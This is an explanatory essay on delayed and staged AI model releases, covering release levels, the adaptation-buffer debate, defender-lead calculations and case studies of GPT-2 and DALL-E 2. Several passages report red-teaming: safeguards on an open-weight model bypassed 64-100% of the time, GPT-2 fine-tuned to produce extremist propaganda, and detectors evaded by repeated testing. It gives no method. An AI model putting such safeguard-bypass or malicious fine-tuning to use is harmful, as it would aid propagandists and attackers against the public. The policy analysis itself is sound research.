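# What delayed and staged AI model releases produced during the delay

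## How a release can be held back, and how to judge what the time produced

After training a model, an AI developer decides who may use it and when. Developers usually test a model for weeks or months and then sell access to anyone who wants it. Some have deliberately taken longer, saying they wanted the time for safety. The first well-known example was OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, which the company released in stages between February and November 2019. Developers have since held back image generators, a voice-cloning system and, in 2026, models that can find and exploit flaws in software.

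General release is the day on which any member of the public or any paying customer can use a model. The interval is the time between the developer having a working model and that day. During the interval, people can test the model, build filters for it, warn others, and repair the systems that an attacker would use it against, or they can do very little. Judging whether an interval was useful takes some care, because the developer might have done the same work after release, and because other companies keep releasing models in the meantime.

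### Ways of holding a model back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels. At one end is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use and whose existence may be a secret even from most of the staff. Next is staged release, in which the developer opens up access in steps over time. With hosted access, people type requests into a web page or chat service while the model runs on the developer's servers. API (application programming interface) access lets customers build software that calls the model, which stays on machines the provider controls. A downloadable model can be run by anyone who has the file and sufficiently powerful hardware. With a fully open system, the developer also releases everything else, including the training data.

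In the industry, "open weights" usually means that anyone can download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Whoever has them can run and alter the model.

Solaiman observes that each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier and control harder. Staged release is a slightly odd fit among the six levels because it is a way of moving along the line, while the other five are fixed positions. Developers have moved along it in several ways.

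A developer can stage a release by size, publishing a small version of the model, watching what people do with it, and publishing larger and more capable versions later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months. A developer can also limit who uses the model, giving it to selected people or organisations but not the public, which is known as restricted access. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, first to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. A third option is to hold back a feature. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API, customers could do little except send it requests. A provider can add fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, later.

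A developer can also keep the whole model private. At first, outsiders could read about Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher but could not use them. When a model is private, the public sees only the samples that the company picks. Solaiman notes that these may show only animals or human silhouettes, which is a poor guide to what an image generator can do.

### Why open weights cannot be taken back

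The developer of a hosted model keeps control of it after release. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the company can watch for abuse, add a filter, close an account or shut the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after launch to comply with a US government directive (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later it was able to switch one of them back on for a small group of defenders.

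A developer can't withdraw open weights once strangers have copied them, because it has no way to find the copies, let alone delete them. Users can also remove the safeguards, which are part of the file they hold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of the release decision, assumes that sophisticated users will do so, but that the safeguards still deter casual abusers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, between 64% and 100% of the time, which suggests that users need little sophistication. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, and ran the tests themselves.

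A developer can move from hosted access to open weights but can't reverse the move, so one that is unsure has a reason to start with hosted access. But a hosted model's weights can leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights afterwards, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The permanence of open weights also has benefits. A hospital or a security researcher with a downloaded model can keep it whatever the developer or a government later decides, and can use it without showing anyone their data.

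### The case for delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, named the argument for buying time the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Her starting point is that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. By her account, it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a gaming chip in a laptop. A model that could help a novice attack a power grid would follow the same path, available at first to one or two companies and before long to almost anyone.

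The buffer is the limited time between those two moments, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Much of what Toner would do with it involves no AI. She suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure what is coming, planning for recovery after a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment, though she says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and means these as a sketch. Modest restrictions can lengthen the buffer by postponing the spread of a capability, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting preparation begin sooner. The buffer can therefore begin before a developer has finished a model and continue after that model's release.

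Toner argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. She thinks this would require increasingly intrusive control as such models needed less hardware, and would fail anyway. She concedes that a buffer may be too short, or the adaptations too hard, to prevent a catastrophe.

Software security has long used the same idea. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the software and publishes it only after allowing time for a fix, by custom 90 days with a possible 30 more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why defenders need the time. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. The paper models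 the contest as a game and finds that giving the defender a new model first helps, while giving it to both sides at once doesn't help the defender and can do harm. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and raising both together still leaves the attacker with the shorter path. However, the game assumes that defenders have the longer path, and the researchers estimated each side's capabilities by polling a panel of language models.

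### The doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think too much effort goes into restricting access to AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, from licences to bans on open weights, and they expect some actors to obtain it anyway. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, the cost of training is insignificant to a state and keeps falling for everyone else, and malicious people can ignore a licensing rule. They also think restriction leaves a society less prepared when it fails. If someone steals a restricted model's weights or trains an equivalent, there may be no other defence ready, and only researchers at a few companies will have had the deep access that safety research needs.

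Their alternative is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". In practice this means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs, through early-warning systems, help for software makers in adopting AI for defence, incident reporting rules and whistleblower protection. More cautiously, they would also encourage open models so that defenders everywhere have them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already stated the underlying aim, which is to reduce the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

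The two Princeton authors have since changed their position slightly. In 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tended to favour defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accepted that AI might upset the balance for a while and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access might help in the short run, but still thought it would gain a few months at most. As precedent they point to fuzzers, programs that hunt for flaws by feeding malformed input to software. Fuzzers outdid any human at the job and were free to all, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems.

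Toner agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more than their titles suggest. All three reject permanent restriction and want a large investment in preparation, but they disagree about whether restriction itself is worthwhile. Toner values the delay and would lengthen it, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the habit of restricting crowds out preparation. Who is right in a given case depends mostly on what people did with the time, and Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that it is easily wasted. Access to a model does little for a water utility that has no staff to use it. Somebody has to decide which defenders come first, turn the model into a tool that fits their work, and get it to them.

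The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it slows down. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to one. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or turn to a comparable foreign model, but a small organisation defending its own network usually can't. If strong attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction lets those attackers use the capability for longer than the defenders. Restriction does stop poorly resourced attackers, because they have almost no substitutes. Each of the four release policies compared in Commey's model comes out best under some set of assumptions, so the model doesn't settle which effect is larger.

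### Five questions to ask of a delay

1. What did the interval produce? The usual products are red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults; misuse classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones; and a system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Repairs to other people's software count too.
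2. Who received it? A safeguard may protect the developer's own customers and nobody else. Early access may go to organisations that were already well defended.
3. Did the work need the delay? A company can go on testing a hosted model and improving its filters after release. It cannot repair other people's systems ahead of attackers if the attackers already have the tool, and it cannot add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded.
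4. Was it in use before a comparable model was available elsewhere? A finished patch that nobody has installed protects nobody.
5. What misuse did anyone see? Silence is weak evidence. The restriction may have worked, attackers may not have been interested, or nobody may have looked, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain of how little anyone knows about the way attackers actually use AI.

### Measuring the defender lead

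The fourth question can be answered by calculating defender lead, which is the date a comparable model reaches attackers minus the date defenders start work. If a company announces restricted access on 1 April but its partners' engineers begin on 1 May, the lead is counted from 1 May. If a rival publicly releases an equivalent model before they begin, the lead is negative.

Software flaws give the clearest test of what a delay produced, because people can count them and date the repairs. The main case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders from April 2026. In a hypothetical example, defenders know of 1,000 flaws, fix 5 a day and have 90 days before attackers get their model. They fix 450, leaving 550 open.

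| Change to the example | Lead (days) | Fixes per day | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5 | 450 | 550 |
| Defenders start 30 days late | 60 | 5 | 300 | 700 |
| Lead grows by 30 days | 120 | 5 | 600 | 400 |
| Fixing rate doubles | 90 | 10 | 900 | 100 |

Extending the lead by thirty days closes another 150 flaws, while doubling the rate of fixing closes another 450. Extra days add flaws fixed at the old rate, whereas doubling the rate adds as many fixes as the whole original lead produced. Doubling therefore closes more flaws unless the extension is longer than the original lead. This matters in practice because, as Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the Mythos Preview programme, the limit used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

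Real flaws differ in importance, and a fix protects users only once they install it. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues report that this used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, so a patch that ships on the last day of the lead may leave users who are slow to install it worse off than before.

Nobody knows the length of a lead in advance, so Commey treats the dates as random. Selected defenders get a head start only if they deploy their protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the scheduled public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and public release comes after a time τ, the probability of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year,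 an average wait of a little over a year. At that rate, if defenders need three months on average and public release comes after three months, they succeed about 57% of the time. Delaying release by another month raises that to about 65%, while halving the defenders' average time instead raises it to about 80%. The formula ignores faulty patches and leaks from the chosen recipients, both of which would lower the odds.

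## GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a person gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it wrote whole passages by repeating that prediction. Given an invented report of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a news story about the scientist who named them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

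AI laboratories often published their code and weights alongside their results, and OpenAI had a strong record of doing so. With GPT-2, it published a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People already did these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that a machine would make them easy to do in bulk.

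OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It thought that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

### Four releases in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release only in May, when it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

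| 2019 | Version released | Published by OpenAI at about the same time | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and code for generating text | Debate over the decision begins |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection | Researchers in Seattle present Grover, a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a model-sharing agreement | Two master's students publish a copy of the full model |
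| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for the full model's text and the partners' findings | Other groups have already released larger models |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and its later ones use the figures in the table.

In May, OpenAI listed what it had weighed before releasing the 355-million-parameter version: how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human work the process still needed, what uses it had seen, and how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the one it was about to release. The delay therefore ended partly because withholding the model no longer kept much from others.

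### Would readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether people would take GPT-2's articles for real news. They recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. In the first round, on 24 July, one group of 125 read a New York Times story about North Korea, and three other groups of 125 read articles that GPT-2 had written from a two-sentence opening. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group had judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

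A person generated GPT-2 articles and picked some of them to show, because the researchers wanted to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% figure therefore applies to a model with a human editor. It suggests what a patient propagandist could do, but it is a poor guide to a model posting on its own.

The Cornell researchers also had readers rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65, and doubling the size again raised it by 0.19. The researchers surveyed different people on different dates for each model, so a gap as small as 0.19 may be noise.

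OpenAI cited these scores in November as a reason to release the full model, since it would be only slightly more convincing than the version already public. The same scores suggest that the last three months of withholding did little to keep people from producing convincing fake news. Anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter version released in August, and OpenAI's technical report that month had described a released version as roughly as good as the full model at producing fake news articles.

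### Could extremists use it?

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 models on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models produced propaganda for each position. This was an early case of what testers now call malicious fine-tuning, in which they train a model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

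The researchers showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 to generate propaganda, but had no evidence that any group had done so or would find the output better than what its own members wrote. Detection software was poor at recognising the propaganda as machine-made, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was using a generator.

The Middlebury method needed only a copy of the weights and a collection of extremist writing. From May, a group with some technical skill could have fine-tuned the public 355-million-parameter version, regardless of what OpenAI did with the larger ones. The Middlebury work helped people understand the risk but did not reduce it, and OpenAI reported the result on the day it released the full model.

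### The detector

OpenAI's main technical defence was a detector for text written by GPT-2. The company built it by further training RoBERTa, an existing language model designed for analysing text, on output from the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and on human writing from the web. It detected about 95% of the text that version produced.

OpenAI said its detector, which caught 95% of GPT-2's text, was not accurate enough to work alone. In August it had estimated that a usable system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such accuracy is needed because most writing online is human, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of them, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. That 5% is an assumption, since OpenAI's 95% covers only GPT-2's text. The detector would flag 9,500 posts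 by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people.

| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Machine posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged posts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95%, five out of six of the posts that the site removed would be the work of real people.

Detection also depended on how a user ran the model. GPT-2 gives a probability for every possible next word, and the user can set the software to choose, for example, among all the words or only the few dozen most likely. Each method leaves different statistical traces, so a detector trained on one may miss text produced by another. OpenAI got more consistent results by training its detector on text generated by several methods. Fine-tuning the generator lowered detection further, and anyone with a serious purpose would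 probably fine-tune. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, one of OpenAI's partners, were studying that problem.

OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, and that detectors trained on it were more accurate. This was a reason to let researchers see text from the withheld model. In May OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples for each model size and setting, including samples from the full model, whose weights were still private.

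In November OpenAI also released the detector, and acknowledged that attackers could now test their text against it until the text passed. It recommended combining the detector with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as the account that posted a text.

### Bias, model-sharing and publication norms

GPT-2 learned prejudices from its training data. OpenAI tested the model for some gender, racial and religious biases and used the results in a model card, a short document describing a model's faults and suitable uses. The University of Oregon, another partner, developed further tests. OpenAI admitted its own tests were not comprehensive and asked researchers to agree on common methods. This work had little to do with the fear of spam that OpenAI had used to justify the delay, but it was probably more useful to people who wanted to build with GPT-2.

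Cornell, Middlebury, Oregon and Texas, the four partners OpenAI named in August, were all research institutions. OpenAI had invited organisations that language models might affect to get in touch, but the list included no social networks, email providers or newspapers, which would have had to find and remove machine-written text. The partners could describe the problem to those organisations but could not filter text on their sites.

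OpenAI needed legal terms for sharing the unreleased models with outsiders. It published its non-commercial agreement so that other laboratories could use it for similar arrangements.

OpenAI also wanted AI researchers to agree on when to hold work back. It discussed this with the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and research groups, at a dinner in the spring and then in a joint project that began in June. It also talked to laboratories building similar models, which was hard because the work was confidential and nobody knew whom to contact.

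Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided in May not to release its large GPT-2 model. The Seattle researchers withheld the larger versions of Grover. In August the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator, HAIM, saying that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. By then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size copy.

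This is the best evidence that the delay changed anyone's behaviour. But the restraint was voluntary and would last only as long as every group with a copy kept to it. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis with a chapter on staged release, Shevlane treats this as a general weakness, because new rules of this kind have an insecure footing in the existing scientific field.

### The search for misuse

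In November OpenAI wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had consulted security experts, followed how people used the released versions, and watched public forums. It found people discussing whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual misuse. It also found people using the model to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions.

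The finding deserves some weight because spammers share tools and advice openly. If GPT-2 had been obviously useful to them, OpenAI would probably have seen someone selling a service or posting a guide. Spammers also already had templates and cheap labour, so a model that needed several attempts and a human editor may not have saved them much.

Users who downloaded the weights ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of their prompts or the model's output. The company could look only for traces elsewhere, such as a spammer's boasts on a forum, which a government propaganda office would not have left. OpenAI also couldn't scan the web for GPT-2's writing with much confidence, since by its own account detection wasn't reliable enough. That unreliability made detection worth studying, but it also made the absence of known cases hard to interpret.

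OpenAI also searched for misuse almost entirely before the full model was public. It could see that the previous release had caused no visible trouble, which was the kind of check staged release was meant to allow. But it had only watched people use the smaller versions, so it could not tell what they would do with the largest. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and that a determined group could build its own model without waiting for a release.

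### Copies of the model

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, others had built several models like it. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence presented Grover, a model that writes and recognises fake news. Its largest version cost about $35,000 to train.

Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, tried to copy GPT-2 directly and announced in June that he had succeeded. He had used a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. With OpenAI's help he then measured his model properly and reported in *Addendum* (2019) that it was much worse. On three standard tests of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it wrote as well as the smallest public GPT-2. He decided not to release it, partly because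 someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. His failure suggests that the secrecy had some effect, since he had the hardware and the published paper but lacked important details.

The effect lasted about two more months. In August, days after OpenAI reported that nobody had released a full-size copy of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published one, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language models. They adapted Grover's published code, used the word-encoding method that OpenAI had released with its small models, and rebuilt the training data from the public description by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google supplied the computing time, worth about $50,000, through a research programme. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests.

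The two beginners who replicated GPT-2 released their model's weights deliberately. They reasoned that many others could replicate it too, so keeping the weights private protected no one, whereas defenders could use the model to recognise machine-written text. They also took OpenAI's August report to mean that their copy would be little more dangerous than the versions already public. Those who had agreed to hold back had no way to stop the release.

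Also in August, the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's. By November the public could already get models as good as GPT-2, so the delay was mostly a demonstration. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models, and said it was finishing its staged release anyway to give the AI community a test case of the whole process.

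### What needed the delay

None of the main studies required the public to be without the model.

| Work | Could it have followed release? | What the delay added |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility survey | Yes | Results before the decision on the full model |
| Extremist fine-tuning | Yes, on any public version | Early warning |
| Samples of the full model's text | Yes | A head start for research on detection |
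| Detector | Yes | Little, since it came out with the full model |
| Bias tests and model card | Yes | Users got the model with a warning attached |
| Sharing agreement | No, as there would have been no unreleased model to share | A template for others |

OpenAI published the samples of GPT-2's writing in May, a little over three months before the students released their copy of the model in August. This gave people studying detection a short head start. OpenAI released its finished detector in November, more than two months after anyone could download a comparable model, so the detector gave defenders no lead.

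Other people worked on detection without special access. In March, researchers at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard were already testing whether language models could spot machine-written text (MIT Technology Review, *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it*, 2019). Much of the benefit of the attention to GPT-2 came from persuading such people to take up the subject, and OpenAI could have raised the alarm while publishing the model.

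The best argument for waiting is that it let OpenAI change its plan. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still affect its decision to release the full model. Neither gave it a reason to stop, but it could have stopped if Cornell had found the full model far more convincing than its predecessors, or if somebody had used the August version for a large fraud. If OpenAI had released the full model in February, it couldn't have recalled the weights. This option was valuable only while others didn't have the model, and others had it by late August.

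### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The most practical objection to the delay was that defenders needed the model. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, in which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced Grover, found that the best other detectors could separate Grover's articles from human ones 73% of the time, while a detector built from Grover could do so 92% of the time. The paper concluded that researchers should release strong generators. Rowan Zellers, its lead author, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that OpenAI had shown journalists its best model while giving researchers only a weaker version. He also reported that Grover could recognise GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on them.

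OpenAI's later work weakens the argument a little. Its detector used a different model, RoBERTa, and caught about 95% of GPT-2's text after training on samples. The two tests used different data and models, so their percentages aren't comparable, but defenders seem to have needed the generator's output more than its weights. That supports OpenAI's decision in May to publish the samples and withhold the model.

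Zellers did not want unlimited release either. His team gave Grover's largest version to more than 30 research groups after checking each applicant. He found this process slow, and unsatisfactory because his team had made up the rules alone. The team later published the largest version for everyone, explaining in the notes that accompany Grover's code that this would do little harm because months had passed and other large models were public (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019).

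Zellers also doubted the danger. Propaganda articles need to stay on message and have a plausible headline, date and author, and existing models could not produce them without a lot of human labour. He expected serious trouble to come from bigger models, which an adversary with money could train without anyone's help.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford University, agreed that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse but thought it had chosen the wrong remedy. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects no one, whereas people who know that photographs can be faked no longer trust every picture they see. He argued that Photoshop had spread everywhere without ruining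 society because everyone knew what it could do. He also pointed out errors in OpenAI's showcase sample, which gives its unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next. If OpenAI insisted on a delay, he thought it should set a release date.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that it had never been so easy to make fake media, and that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true. The comparison has another problem. Scepticism protects a reader from one false article, but someone who floods a website with ten thousand invented comments may only need to bury the real ones, even if nobody believes the fakes. Zhang's remedy deals mainly with whether people believe fake text, but the fears OpenAI listed in February were mainly about its volume.

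He also warned that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and that AI research would lose the openness that had helped it move quickly. Researchers who couldn't afford to reproduce a model would lose most, a complaint that VentureBeat also reported. The cost of replicating GPT-2 was modest for a company but large for a graduate student without a sponsor. OpenAI's partnerships helped four institutions, and its public samples helped people studying detection, but linguists who wanted to know how the full model worked had to wait.

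Some people thought OpenAI was after attention. VentureBeat mentioned the accusation of a publicity stunt alongside OpenAI's change to its non-profit status in March and the $1 billion it later raised from Microsoft. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute and had approved of a staged release for Grover, applauded the intention but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Outsiders can't check OpenAI's motives, which could have included both caution and publicity. The surveys, samples and partnerships were more work than a stunt required, but the announcement did bring the company a great deal of attention.

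Jeremy Howard, who ran the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)* the day after the announcement. He set out the case for release because he thought it had received little careful argument, but added that he was not ready to say whether OpenAI had been wrong.

OpenAI replied that the staged release was meant as practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day have to handle much more dangerous systems and had no historical examples from their own field to learn from, so OpenAI was creating some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

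If the purpose was to practise staged release, GPT-2 was a sensible choice because it was easily copied and not very harmful. The low risk of harm also made it a poor test of whether a delay protects anyone. OpenAI learned how to run a staged release and how quickly others could release a comparable model before it was complete.

### Detection and propaganda since 2019

OpenAI had called detection a long-term challenge, and it was still difficult years later. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, the company released a new classifier for machine-written text. In OpenAI's own test, it correctly identified 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The task had become harder since 2019, when the detector only had to identify text from one known model.

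Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the essays as machine-written. Detectors tend to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words. These writers are therefore more likely to face the false accusations that make a 95% detector impractical.

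*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looking back on the GPT-2 decision. Clark believed that well-informed forecasts of AI risks do come true, but that forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of those risks. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone using an imagined future risk to justify a policy today. He still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

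The kind of propaganda OpenAI had feared did appear, but several years later and with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its services, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience through them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI tools to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to what OpenAI had described in February 2019, when it was concerned that people could produce more false news with the same effort.

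## DALL-E 2 and Voice Engine: image and voice generators held back from 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that turns a written description into a picture, and let 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people use it. It then widened access in steps until 28 September, when anyone could sign up. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions and eventually published the full model's weights, whereas it gave progressively more people access to DALL-E 2 without publishing the weights.

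The steps below come mainly from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) and the company's earlier posts.

| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 invited people | |
| May | Up to 1,000 more a week from a waiting list | |
| July | A paid service, with invitations to 1 million people | |
| August | The same | Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion on the 22nd |
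| September | Anyone, from the 28th | |

An article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reports that 23 outside researchers red-teamed DALL-E 2 in February, before the preview, and advised OpenAI to limit it to trusted users.

### Cleaning the training data

OpenAI tried to make DALL-E 2 unable to draw sexual or very violent pictures by filtering them out of its training data, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It trained classifiers to find these pictures and set them to remove harmless images rather than miss harmful ones, reasoning that it could always teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, most of it harmless.

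As a side effect, the filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, perhaps because the original collection showed women in sexual contexts more often than men. When OpenAI trained GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and prompted it for a chief executive, almost all the images showed men.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. For example, if a filter removes three quarters of the dogs and half of the cats from a collection with equal numbers of each, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI used a small classifier to estimate the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, then counted that picture p/(1 − p) times in training, so a picture with a p of 0.8 counted four times. After this reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man"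 and "woman" shrank to about 1%.

The company also removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, because models tended to memorise images that appeared in it many times. An earlier model had reproduced a few hundred training images when OpenAI tried 50,000 prompts, while a model trained without the duplicates reproduced none.

OpenAI had to do all of this before it trained DALL-E 2, so none of it resulted from the preview. OpenAI did publish the explanation during the preview, by mid-July. That was useful to other developers because filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that someone publishing a model's weights can copy.

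### Filters, faces and diversity

During the preview, OpenAI worked on the service around the model. It improved the filters that check requests and uploaded pictures, and the monitoring it used to find and suspend abusive accounts.

OpenAI both loosened and tightened its rules on faces in DALL-E 2. At first it asked users not to share realistic pictures with faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported that it had relaxed this rule by late June. In July OpenAI said the system was rejecting uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. Users could therefore generate a realistic picture of an invented person but could not easily start from a photograph of a real one.

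Also in July, OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts that specify no race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not give the shares behind that ratio, so the improvement may have started from a very low base. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, researchers who experimented with the tool thought it was quietly adding words such as "black" or "female" to their prompts. If so, the change did not reduce the bias in the model itself.

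Early users had flagged biased pictures, which helped OpenAI design and test this change. Complaints from users of a public service would have helped in the same way, and OpenAI could have applied the fix for everyone at once. Because of the preview, fewer people saw biased pictures before the fix.

### What early users did

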